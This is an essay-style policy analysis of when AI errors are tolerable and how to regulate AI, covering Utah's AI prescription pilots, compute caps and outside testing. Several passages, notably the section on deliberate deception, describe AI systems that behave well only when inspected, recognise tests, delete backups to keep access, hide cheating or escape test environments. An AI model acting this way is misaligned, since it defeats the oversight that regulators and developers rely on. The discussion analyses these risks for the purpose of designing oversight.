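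The two original examples differ in more than their averages. If the first system's errors are independent, it will make about 10,000 of them, and the total loss will almost certainly be between $970,000 and $1.03 million. A company can budget for that and study the errors to prevent new ones. The second system will lose either nothing or about a third of what the American economy produces in a year. No insurer could pay for that loss, and there would be no earlier errors to learn from. Such small chances also add up, so if companies made a thousand of these decisions a day, the chance of at least one disaster within a year would be about 31%.

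### Conditions for a tolerable error

People usually deal with complicated problems by trying something, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. In *Averting Catastrophe*, the political scientists Morone and Woodhouse (1988) argue that this method works badly if errors can affect a very large area, if their effects are irreversible, if there are too many possible sources of trouble to watch, or if the effects take years to appear. For example, persuasive evidence that the pesticide DDT was harmful took about 25 years to accumulate.

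These difficulties suggest five conditions under which an AI error is easiest to tolerate: someone notices it in time, the harm is limited, people can reverse the harm, the error is independent of other errors, and someone can compensate the people it hurts.

Whether people notice an error depends partly on the system's design. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) compares two systems that are both right 91% of the time. One gives no sign of its errors, and the other flags every error before anyone acts on it. An institution can trust the second much more. In the paper's small test, a system designed to flag doubtful decisions made two errors and sent both to a human reviewer, while two ordinary systems made five and six errors without any warning.

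A reviewer also needs time. Public defenders may have to watch hours of video to find out whether an AI missed something, and a case that once came with one dashboard recording may now come with twelve video streams. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents that left no time for review because agents completed important actions faster than anyone could react.

Independence matters because one fault can affect many decisions at once. Suppose the million $100 decisions all depend on the same component, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. The expected harm is still $1 million, but the actual loss will be either nothing or $100 million. Extra copies of a model give little protection against such a fault. If n forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only about this many independent forecasters:

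n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they answered 67.6% of the questions correctly, no better than a single copy's 70.2%.

Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since every forecaster is likely to get a surprising event wrong. But *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Builder,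 Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote among programs from five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

Compensation requires someone who is able and obliged to pay. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that Anthropic offers its services "as is" and at the user's risk, and that Replit, a coding platform, disclaims responsibility for losses caused by errors. Someone harmed by an error may never have agreed to those terms.

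The table applies the five conditions to four errors.

| Error | Noticed in time? | Limited? | Reversible? | Independent? | Compensable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation of an email to a hotel | Usually, when the reply makes no sense | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| One mistaken prescription | Often, by a pharmacist | To one patient | Not always | Yes, if it is one doctor's slip | Partly, since money doesn't restore health |
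| The same fault copied across millions of users | Perhaps sooner, because more people see it | Only by the number of users | An update stops new errors but may not undo old harm | No | Only if the developer can pay everyone |
| An agent that hides what it did | No | Nobody knows | Perhaps not by the time someone finds out | Not if its copies hide the same thing | Not until someone finds out |

The translation error is easy to tolerate only because so little depends on it. People who need a translation are unlikely to notice a mistake in it, and the same wrong word in a medical consent form could lead to an operation the patient didn't want. A mistaken prescription can do permanent harm, but society tolerates some of these errors because medicines help far more people than the errors hurt and pharmacists catch many of them. So an error can be tolerable without meeting all five conditions,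 but if the harm is hard to reverse, the checks beforehand have to be better.

A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model with one update, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor overnight. But the fault may do a lot of harm before it is corrected. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for managing AI's errors. They recall the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many machines ran the same software, and worry that restricting who may build powerful AI would similarly leave society dependent on a few models. A compute cap that kept out new competitors could have this effect. But allowing everyone to build more capable models wouldn't guarantee variety either, if those models increasingly make the same mistakes.

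The conditions that make errors tolerable can also get worse over time. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous industries stay safe because people can report mistakes, challenge decisions and recover, and that AI may weaken these abilities. For instance, a pharmacist who has approved thousands of correct AI prescriptions may stop reading them carefully.

### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

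Some accidents result from a combination of errors rather than a single one. The American sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. As he explains in *Accidents, Normal*, four failures together caused it. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training.

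Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody expects. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or delay a decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow thinks they will eventually have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, though they may be rare. If such a system could kill hundreds of people at once, he would abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

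Perrow's advice could support a ban on some AI systems, but a compute cap isn't based on complexity or coupling. A small model that automatically controls a power grid is part of a tightly coupled system, while a huge model that drafts letters for a person to check is not. However, capable agents can create connections that nobody designed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, had found their own ways to reach the internet and one another. If more capable agents are better at this, limiting capability also limits how tightly coupled a system can become.

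Perrow also explains that catastrophes are much rarer than accidents because they require several conditions to occur together. A gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people in 1984. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but none coincided with the other necessary conditions, such as the wrong wind direction and a large population nearby. A long record without a catastrophe can therefore be due largely to luck.

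Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and power grid operators, and called them high-reliability organisations. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) describes how these organisations study near misses and treat a period without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They also seek several explanations for anything odd, practise dealing with surprises, and let anyone halt operations. Dietterich, a computer scientist, would use AI for high-risk work only where the people around it can operate like this.

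Dietterich's example is face recognition. In 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales Police in Britain found 234 people wanted for arrest, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alerts were wrong. He thinks this can still work if officers check each alert carefully. The same software would not be tolerable in the body camera of an officer facing someone believed to be armed, even if its error rate were the same, because the officer would have no time to check.

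The two schools disagree about whether good habits are enough. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces, and Perrow reports that high-reliability theory did worse. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both. They point out that the organisations in the reliability studies were mostly loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. These organisations also understood their technology almost completely. NASA, by contrast, flew the Space Shuttle with over 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its roughly 4,000 most critical components. AI developers are closer to NASA's position, since they can't read a model's aims from its parameters.

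But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow gave up too soon, because he considered only redundancy, meaning backups and extra safety devices. These can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can also limit the damage without foreseeing every cause, as lifeboats do whatever the reason a ship sinks. This is a good reply to the claim that dangerous systems must fail disastrously. It supports redesigning AI systems before banning them, as long as people can still limit the damage when something goes wrong.

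### Expected value and extinction

Expected value is a good guide when losses are recoverable and average out over many decisions. It can mislead when a single loss makes recovery impossible. Suppose a gambler stakes everything, every round, on a bet with a 60% chance of tripling the money and a 40% chance of losing it all. The average gain is 80% a round. After ten rounds, the average result is 357 times the original stake, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing. Human extinction is a loss of this kind, because nobody would be left to benefit from better luck later.

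Another problem is that even a tiny chance of so large a loss carries great weight. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting everyone who might live in the future makes the number far larger, and almost any chance of extinction then outweighs everything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach "unviable" for AI. Car insurers can estimate risks from past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither a useful record nor a precise model. Any comparison of the deaths a halt might prevent with those it might cause depends on this kind of guess.

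*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives no probability of extinction, but its analysis helps explain why guesses differ so much. For extinction to happen, an initial failure has to occur, it has to spread, the safeguards have to fail, and people have to lose every realistic chance of recovery. The total probability is 1 in 16 if each of these four steps has an even chance of following the last, and 1 in 10,000 if each has one chance in ten.

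Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But astronomers could measure the asteroid without adding to the danger, whereas the decisive evidence about a dangerous AI system might come from training it. A legislator who can't estimate the risk also can't assume it is small, so rejecting a cap is a decision made in ignorance too.

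Narayanan and Kapoor also object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a strong objection to a broad ban that depends on one group's forecasts. It is weaker when the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it, since they can also reasonably object to others imposing that risk on them.

The precautionary principle, the main alternative to expected value, calls for preventing serious harm before there is proof that it will occur. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends precaution when the stakes are high, the facts uncertain and decisions urgent. However, a rule against anything that *might* cause extinction would be useless, because a cap could conceivably cause it too, for instance by depriving people of an AI system they needed to stop an engineered pandemic.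 The political scientist Wildavsky argues in *Searching for Safety* that taking risks often makes life safer, and that learning to recover from errors is usually better than trying to prevent them all. But he agrees that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance.

Morone and Woodhouse offer a more practical form of precaution. When a catastrophe is possible, they would assume the worst instead of the most likely outcome, limit the possible damage, and test for problems before experience reveals them. They found parts of this approach in American policy on toxic chemicals, nuclear power and genetic engineering. None of these had caused a catastrophe in the United States, although Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge luck may have helped.

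A sensible compromise for AI is to judge repairable errors by their expected value, and to set a separate limit on the chance of ruin wherever there is a plausible path to it. How low to set that limit is a political choice. Such a limit could justify banning a system with dangerous abilities, but it justifies a compute cap only to the extent that training compute predicts those abilities.

### Deliberate deception

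Checks designed for random mistakes work only if the mistakes occur in the decisions people inspect. If a system gets 1% of its decisions wrong at random, an inspector who checks 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. A deceptive system that can tell when someone is checking will behave well all 300 times, and checking another 3,000 decisions would not expose it.

Deception also makes the expected-harm formula misleading, because the formula uses the average chance of error and the average loss. Suppose that, of a thousand decisions, one could lose $1 billion and the rest $100 each. A system that errs at random 0.1% of the time has an expected loss of about $1 million. A system that misbehaves only on the billion-dollar decision has the same error rate but loses $1 billion. The other conditions for tolerance may also fail. An agent trying to keep its access might delete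 the backups people need to reverse its actions, and several copies might help one another avoid detection.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect organisations to give a system more responsibility only after it has proved reliable in less important work. A robot that robbed a shop because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never be given that responsibility. This is a good answer to the fear that a system will take instructions too literally. But organisations couldn't use a good record to tell an honest system from one that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity.

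Their stronger argument is that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception, while attackers normally have no such access to their target. A deceptive model would then have to disguise its reasoning as well as its behaviour. That protection depends on how well the inspection methods work, which is harder to evaluate when models recognise tests.

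Even if Hägele and colleagues are right that AI systems will fail erratically more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal, the rarer kind of failure could do most of the damage. Deceptive systems will also make mistakes, which may expose them. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating, but Hugging Face still detected the intrusion. In the discussion of the online post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, its author accepts that a system's errors might spoil a plan to kill people, but expects this protection to become tiny in the long run. A commenter adds that developers will keep fixing the failures they can see, since these make a product less useful, until only those that nobody can anticipate or fix remain. Each year without a disaster would then make some people less careful, even if the danger had not fallen.

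## Regulating deployment instead of scale

Supporters of use-based regulation would let companies train models of any size but set conditions for each use. They want to treat AI like medicine and aviation, where governments have long kept ordinary errors tolerable without banning hospitals or aircraft. Much of what AI gets wrong today is also ordinary error, although deceptive systems are the hardest case for any regulator.

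### From classifying uses to paying for harm

Regulators who follow this approach start by asking how much harm a wrong answer could do. The Utah Office of AI Policy, for example, lets companies try out AI in licensed professions. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it is less willing to allow a trial the more harm an error could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. By this standard, a system that suggests films needs almost no supervision, while one that sets insulin doses needs a great deal.

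Deployment rules should be stricter when the stakes are higher. Before release, the developer tests the system on cases with known answers. It then offers the system to a small group of users, and to more people only if the early results are good. The system may take only actions from a permitted list, and a person approves any decision where a mistake could cause serious harm. Once the system is in use, the developer reports incidents, the regulator can withdraw a faulty system, and liability law determines who pays for the harm.

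| Step | Errors it catches best | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying uses by stakes | Use of an unproven system where a mistake would be very costly | Harm from a use that looked harmless |
| Testing before release | Frequent errors on familiar kinds of case | Rare errors, new situations, misbehaviour that a model hides during tests |
| Release in stages | Errors that appear only with real users | Errors too rare to occur among the early users |
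| Limits on permitted actions | Any error that would require a forbidden action | Bad choices among the permitted actions |
| Human review | Mistakes that an expert can see in the record | Mistakes caused by something missing from the record |
| Incident reporting | Faults that form a pattern across many users | Harm that nobody connects with the system |
| Withdrawal | Repetition of a known fault | Harm already done, and copies outside the developer's control |
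| Liability | Carelessness that a developer could have afforded to avoid | Losses larger than the developer can pay |

In practice, these steps miss some of the same errors. A doctor who checks a prescription by reading the AI's notes will miss a symptom that the AI never asked about, and so will an inspector who later samples the same notes. Together, the steps therefore catch fewer errors than they would if they failed independently, in which case three steps that each missed one error in ten would let through only one in a thousand. Limits on actions are the most reliable step because they work even if nobody understands what went wrong. A system with no means of ordering opioids can't prescribe them, even if it makes a mistake, is misaligned or has been tricked by a patient.

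### Utah's AI prescriptions

The New York company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah on 5 October 2026. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that the company calls this the first American pilot in which a state regulator has let AI issue initial prescriptions. Adult patients answer questions and scan their faces, then receive a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription within 10 to 15 minutes. The service costs $4.99 a month.

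The system may prescribe only mild treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a stronger acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. If a patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne, the system must refuse to treat them or refer them to a doctor. With these limits, most wrong prescriptions would do little more than irritate the skin or fail to work. The limits would not prevent harm if the AI mistook a more serious disease for acne and delayed its treatment.

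Supervision loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. In the second stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes this stage as covering roughly the next 500 patients, which would bring the total to about 600. In the third stage, a physician reviews a random 10% of prescriptions each month, along with every case involving a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

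To advance to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Nolla must carry insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or show that it can pay for them itself. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, the way many software companies do.

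How small an error rate could these reviews detect? If the AI makes errors at a rate e, independently, the chance of at least one error among n reviewed prescriptions is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^n

The table assumes one prescription per patient and a reviewer who recognises every error.

| Error rate | First 100 prescriptions | First 500 prescriptions | 10% sample of the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
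| 1% | 63% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The reviews would almost certainly expose a system that got one prescription in twenty wrong, but would probably miss a fault that affected one in ten thousand. If n cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably (with 95% confidence) below about 3/n. A first stage without errors would therefore show only that errors probably affect less than 3% of patients, and 500 patients without an error would lower that limit to 0.6%.

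The 95% agreement target works fairly well as a filter. If physicians would disagree with the AI on 10% of prescriptions in the long run, it would have only about a 6% chance of passing a test of 100. The 10% sample is weaker because it misses, on average, nine errors for each one it catches. Missed errors matter more when a cream is useless, since the result may look like stubborn acne, than when it causes a painful rash, which the patient will report.

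The first 100 patients may also include nobody from a small group for whom the AI fails. If it fails only for people with a condition that affects 1 in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of those 100 patients will have the condition. The state has already corrected a similar weakness in another pilot. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, could originally move to its second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of little more than one for each of the 191 drugs on its list. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications and has removed two drugs from the list.

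Nolla's first stage lasts at least four weeks and its second at least eight, so sampling cannot begin before 28 December 2026. Doctronic, which signed its agreement in January, provides the best results so far. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information about the rest. After a second physician reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two had approved 97% of the renewals.

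Only the 97% would meet Nolla's target, and neither figure would meet the standard that the Utah Department of Commerce, which oversees the pilots, set for another company, Legion Health. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The 97% is also generous, because the second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had withheld agreement, which could only raise the rate. All the physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. When the pilot began, Doctronic told Fortune (2026) that its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, although that figure may measure something different.

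Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. If two doctors agree nine times in ten, a 98% target requires the AI to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other. But a doctor and an AI can agree and both be wrong. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement rates alone don't establish safety, because a refill request may be a doctor's chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic's reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered, so their approval is weak evidence that it asked everything it should have.

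About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused because a physician was still checking every renewal, but offered the board a larger part in the review. The two sides have since formed a joint working group. Compromise is still possible because officials can change the rules, remove drugs or cancel the pilot.

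Regulating each use separately takes a lot of work. Utah has asked its board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, each of which needs its own limits, targets and clinical reviewers. A general-purpose model may have thousands of uses. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out through trials. Trials on a few hundred patients can show that AI acne prescriptions are safe enough, but regulators would need about three million trials without a disaster to show by the same method that one occurs in fewer than one in a million trials.

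### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Governments can also make society better at withstanding and recovering from errors and attacks, whoever causes them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making this resilience the main defence against catastrophic risks. They also want governments to put a high priority on reducing uncertainty about AI. They oppose drastic measures that assume superintelligence would be hard to control, because they think such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

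The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI would change the labour market slowly, but not their views on safety. He argued that AI's abilities emerge in ways that even developers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. They replied in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking.

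Even if Congress passed a compute cap in the usual way, the cap would forbid training before anyone had shown that the model was harmful, and it would burden developers instead of the criminals who might misuse their models. The objection to burdening developers is fair when the worry is misuse, but it is much weaker when the worry is misalignment, because then the developer creates the danger.

Their main practical argument is that restrictions would be difficult to enforce. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI. Open-weight models are only months behind the best private ones, so governments that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have to control which models people could publish and perhaps what researchers could share. A single breakthrough that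 made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective, and the damage would be greater if society had neglected its other defences.

The claim about bottlenecks goes too far, since large training runs need specialised chips that only a few factories can make. But better methods do weaken any control based on chips, which is why Scher and colleagues' treaty includes the restrictions on research that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

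Narayanan and Kapoor base their optimism about resilience on the history of cybersecurity. When worms spread across the early internet and teenagers could bring down major websites, society responded with better software, faster updates and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers. Tools that find software flaws on a scale no human can match later became freely available, and they helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor favor screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help regardless of which AI model an attacker used, or whether they used AI at all.

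Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to be smooth, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money, which the American government does badly. This is a serious weakness, because Congress could pass a cap in a single law, whereas thousands of hospitals would each have to improve their defences. They still lean towards resilience, but they don't reject every restriction. They consider export controls on chips a modest measure, and think that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

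Some critics consider their framework too narrow. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. The case for resilience concerns how to limit damage, so this objection doesn't refute it. A more direct objection is that resilience works only if society survives the initial damage and keeps control of its defences.

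Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their reply before the Hugging Face incident, when the federal order of June 2026 was still a rumour. The victim recovered quickly and relied on an open-weight model to analyse the attack, which fits their argument. But their essay is mostly about people who misuse AI, and the attackers in this case were AI agents inside a developer's own test.

### Testing the use or testing the model

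Besides setting duties for large general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants, grading exams, assessing credit and controlling critical infrastructure. Developers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their data, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy. The organisations that use the systems must monitor them. A small model that ranks job applicants therefore has to meet requirements that don't apply to a far larger one that drafts emails.

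In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating the most powerful models, whatever their use. He compares them to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. His plan would require a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of training compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

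If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. This power would apply only to the four risks, with safeguards against political favouritism. A federal agency could do the testing, or the government could authorise private testers and inspect their work. Companies would also have to protect their models against theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas. They could still train models above the compute threshold, but doing so would make them subject to these requirements.

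Each system covers harms that the other misses. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects women would fall outside Amodei's four risks. Helping someone make a virus isn't one of the EU's high-risk uses, although the Act's separate duties for the most capable models may apply to a chatbot that does so. Amodei worries more that regulators will delay useful applications of AI than that they will overlook dangers in them. He wants drug regulators, for example, to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and clinical experiments. The EU, by contrast, has detailed rules for applications of AI.

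The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers know what makes a wing fail, and investigators can examine the wreckage after a crash. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more safely during the test. Amodei acknowledges that rules can be poorly targeted. In Anthropic's own voluntary policies, he writes, requirements of little importance can take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks are left out. He therefore supported only transparency laws until he thought the dangers were clear enough to test for.

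He also expects that AI may one day, perhaps relatively soon, resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments may then need harsher measures. His disagreement with supporters of a cap is therefore partly about timing. He would wait for evidence of each new danger before tightening the rules, while they think the evidence might not appear until a catastrophe happens.

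Other AI companies have proposed outside testing. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares Amodei's plan with those of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman. Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government supervises, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become compulsory. Altman prefers an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies.

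Critics suspect the companies of seeking rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to a compute cap. A high threshold would at least spare small companies the cost of the tests. A greater danger is that the testers would come to depend on the companies that pay them.

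### Where deployment rules fall short

Deployment rules are based on the assumption that the public is the first to use a new system. With frontier models, the first users are the developer's staff and AI agents. The Hugging Face incident began before any release. Amodei's plan would test for loss of control, but the power it would give the government is to block deployment. If the test took place just before release, the model might already have spent months inside the company writing software and helping to train its successor. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI research.

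Supporters of deployment rules reply that the law can treat internal use as deployment. California's SB 53 already requires some reporting on internal use, and SB 27 would delay internal use for frontier research. A stricter law could require a model to pass its tests before it got access to company systems. Companies could then release it internally in stages, much as Utah does with patients. A new model might first work in a sealed environment, then on low-risk tasks with human approval, and only later as an unsupervised agent.

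Someone would have to check that companies followed these rules. The embedded evaluators that Amodei wants inside every leading company could do this, because they would watch training and internal use instead of receiving a finished model for a few weeks. They might also pass on warnings that get lost within a company, as the early signs of trouble did at OpenAI.

Evaluators can help only if they see the relevant records, may publish what they find, and can bring it to someone with the power to stop the work. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company grants this access and could later narrow it. A law could make access a condition of training large models and give a regulator the power to act on the evaluators' reports. The government can already act against a nuclear plant based on reports from resident inspectors. Even with such a law, evaluators would depend heavily on the company's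 automated monitoring, since no team could review everything that thousands of agents do, and developers' monitoring still has gaps.

Utah can order Nolla to switch off its system because Nolla controls it, but nobody can recall a model that has been stolen or openly published, and anyone with the necessary skill can remove its safeguards. A regulator therefore has to intervene before an open-weight model is published, and staged release is hardly possible. A government could require more demanding tests before publication and strong security against theft. If these failed, society would have to rely on resilience. A cap has a clear advantage here because it stops larger models from being trained, so there are none to steal or leak, but it does nothing about powerful models that are already public.

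Some harm happens too quickly to correct. Utah's 24-hour deadline for reporting severe incidents suits a clinic that treats a few dozen people a day, but an agent that takes ten actions a second would take 864,000 in that time. For such agents, regulators could require automatic shutdowns, speed limits, and human approval for anything irreversible. These measures would make the agents slower and less useful, so companies and customers would constantly want to relax them.

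Models that recognise tests weaken both testing and staged release. A system that behaved well only because it recognised that two doctors were reading every prescription could pass Utah's first stage. Regulators can make such behaviour harder to sustain by building tests from real work, continuing to check at random times after release, and examining the model's internal workings. Each method makes hidden misbehaviour more likely to be caught, but none shows how the model would act if it could tell for certain that nobody was watching. Limits on the model's actions remain useful because they don't depend on accurate test results, but they fail if the model can find a way around them, and more capable models are better at doing so.

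Liability does little to prevent the worst outcomes. The threat of a lawsuit encourages a company to prevent losses only up to about its own value, since it can't pay more than it has. A disaster costing twice that value would bankrupt the company, and so would one costing a hundred times as much, so liability gives it no more reason to prevent the larger one. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit only somewhat.

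### Deployment rules under a compute cap

A government could combine deployment rules with a cap. For example, it could adopt Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, require Amodei's tests for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and regulate dangerous uses of models of any size. A company could then train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but would have to submit it to outside testers, and the government could block its release. If the model passed, a clinic that wanted it to prescribe drugs would still have to start with a small group of patients under full supervision. The company could not legally train a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, whatever its earlier test results.

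In such a system, deployment rules would deal with frequent errors that people can correct, while the cap would stop developers from training models whose worst failures no trial could safely reveal. The rules would also produce some of the evidence needed to decide when to raise the cap. A legislature would have a reason to allow a larger run if embedded evaluators found that developers could detect hidden misbehaviour in models near the limit, and a reason to wait if agents kept escaping from test environments.

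The two policies conflict when a larger model would be safer to use. Suppose a new prescribing system made half as many errors as the old one, but took more compute to train than the cap allowed. A regulator concerned with patients would want to approve it, but the cap would keep the worse system in use. Anthropic's preliminary audits suggest that larger models could also be safer in how they behave, because models with better pretraining scored lower for misbehaviour. A cap would also encourage companies to get more out of permitted models through longer reasoning and larger teams of agents, so regulators would have to watch deployment more closely.

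The exemptions in Scher and colleagues' treaty, for uses such as medical technology, would ease this conflict. An exemption is fairly safe for a model that was trained only on medical scans and can do nothing else. It would be much riskier for a general-purpose model that a company promised to use only in hospitals, because a thief, or the company itself, could use it for other purposes.
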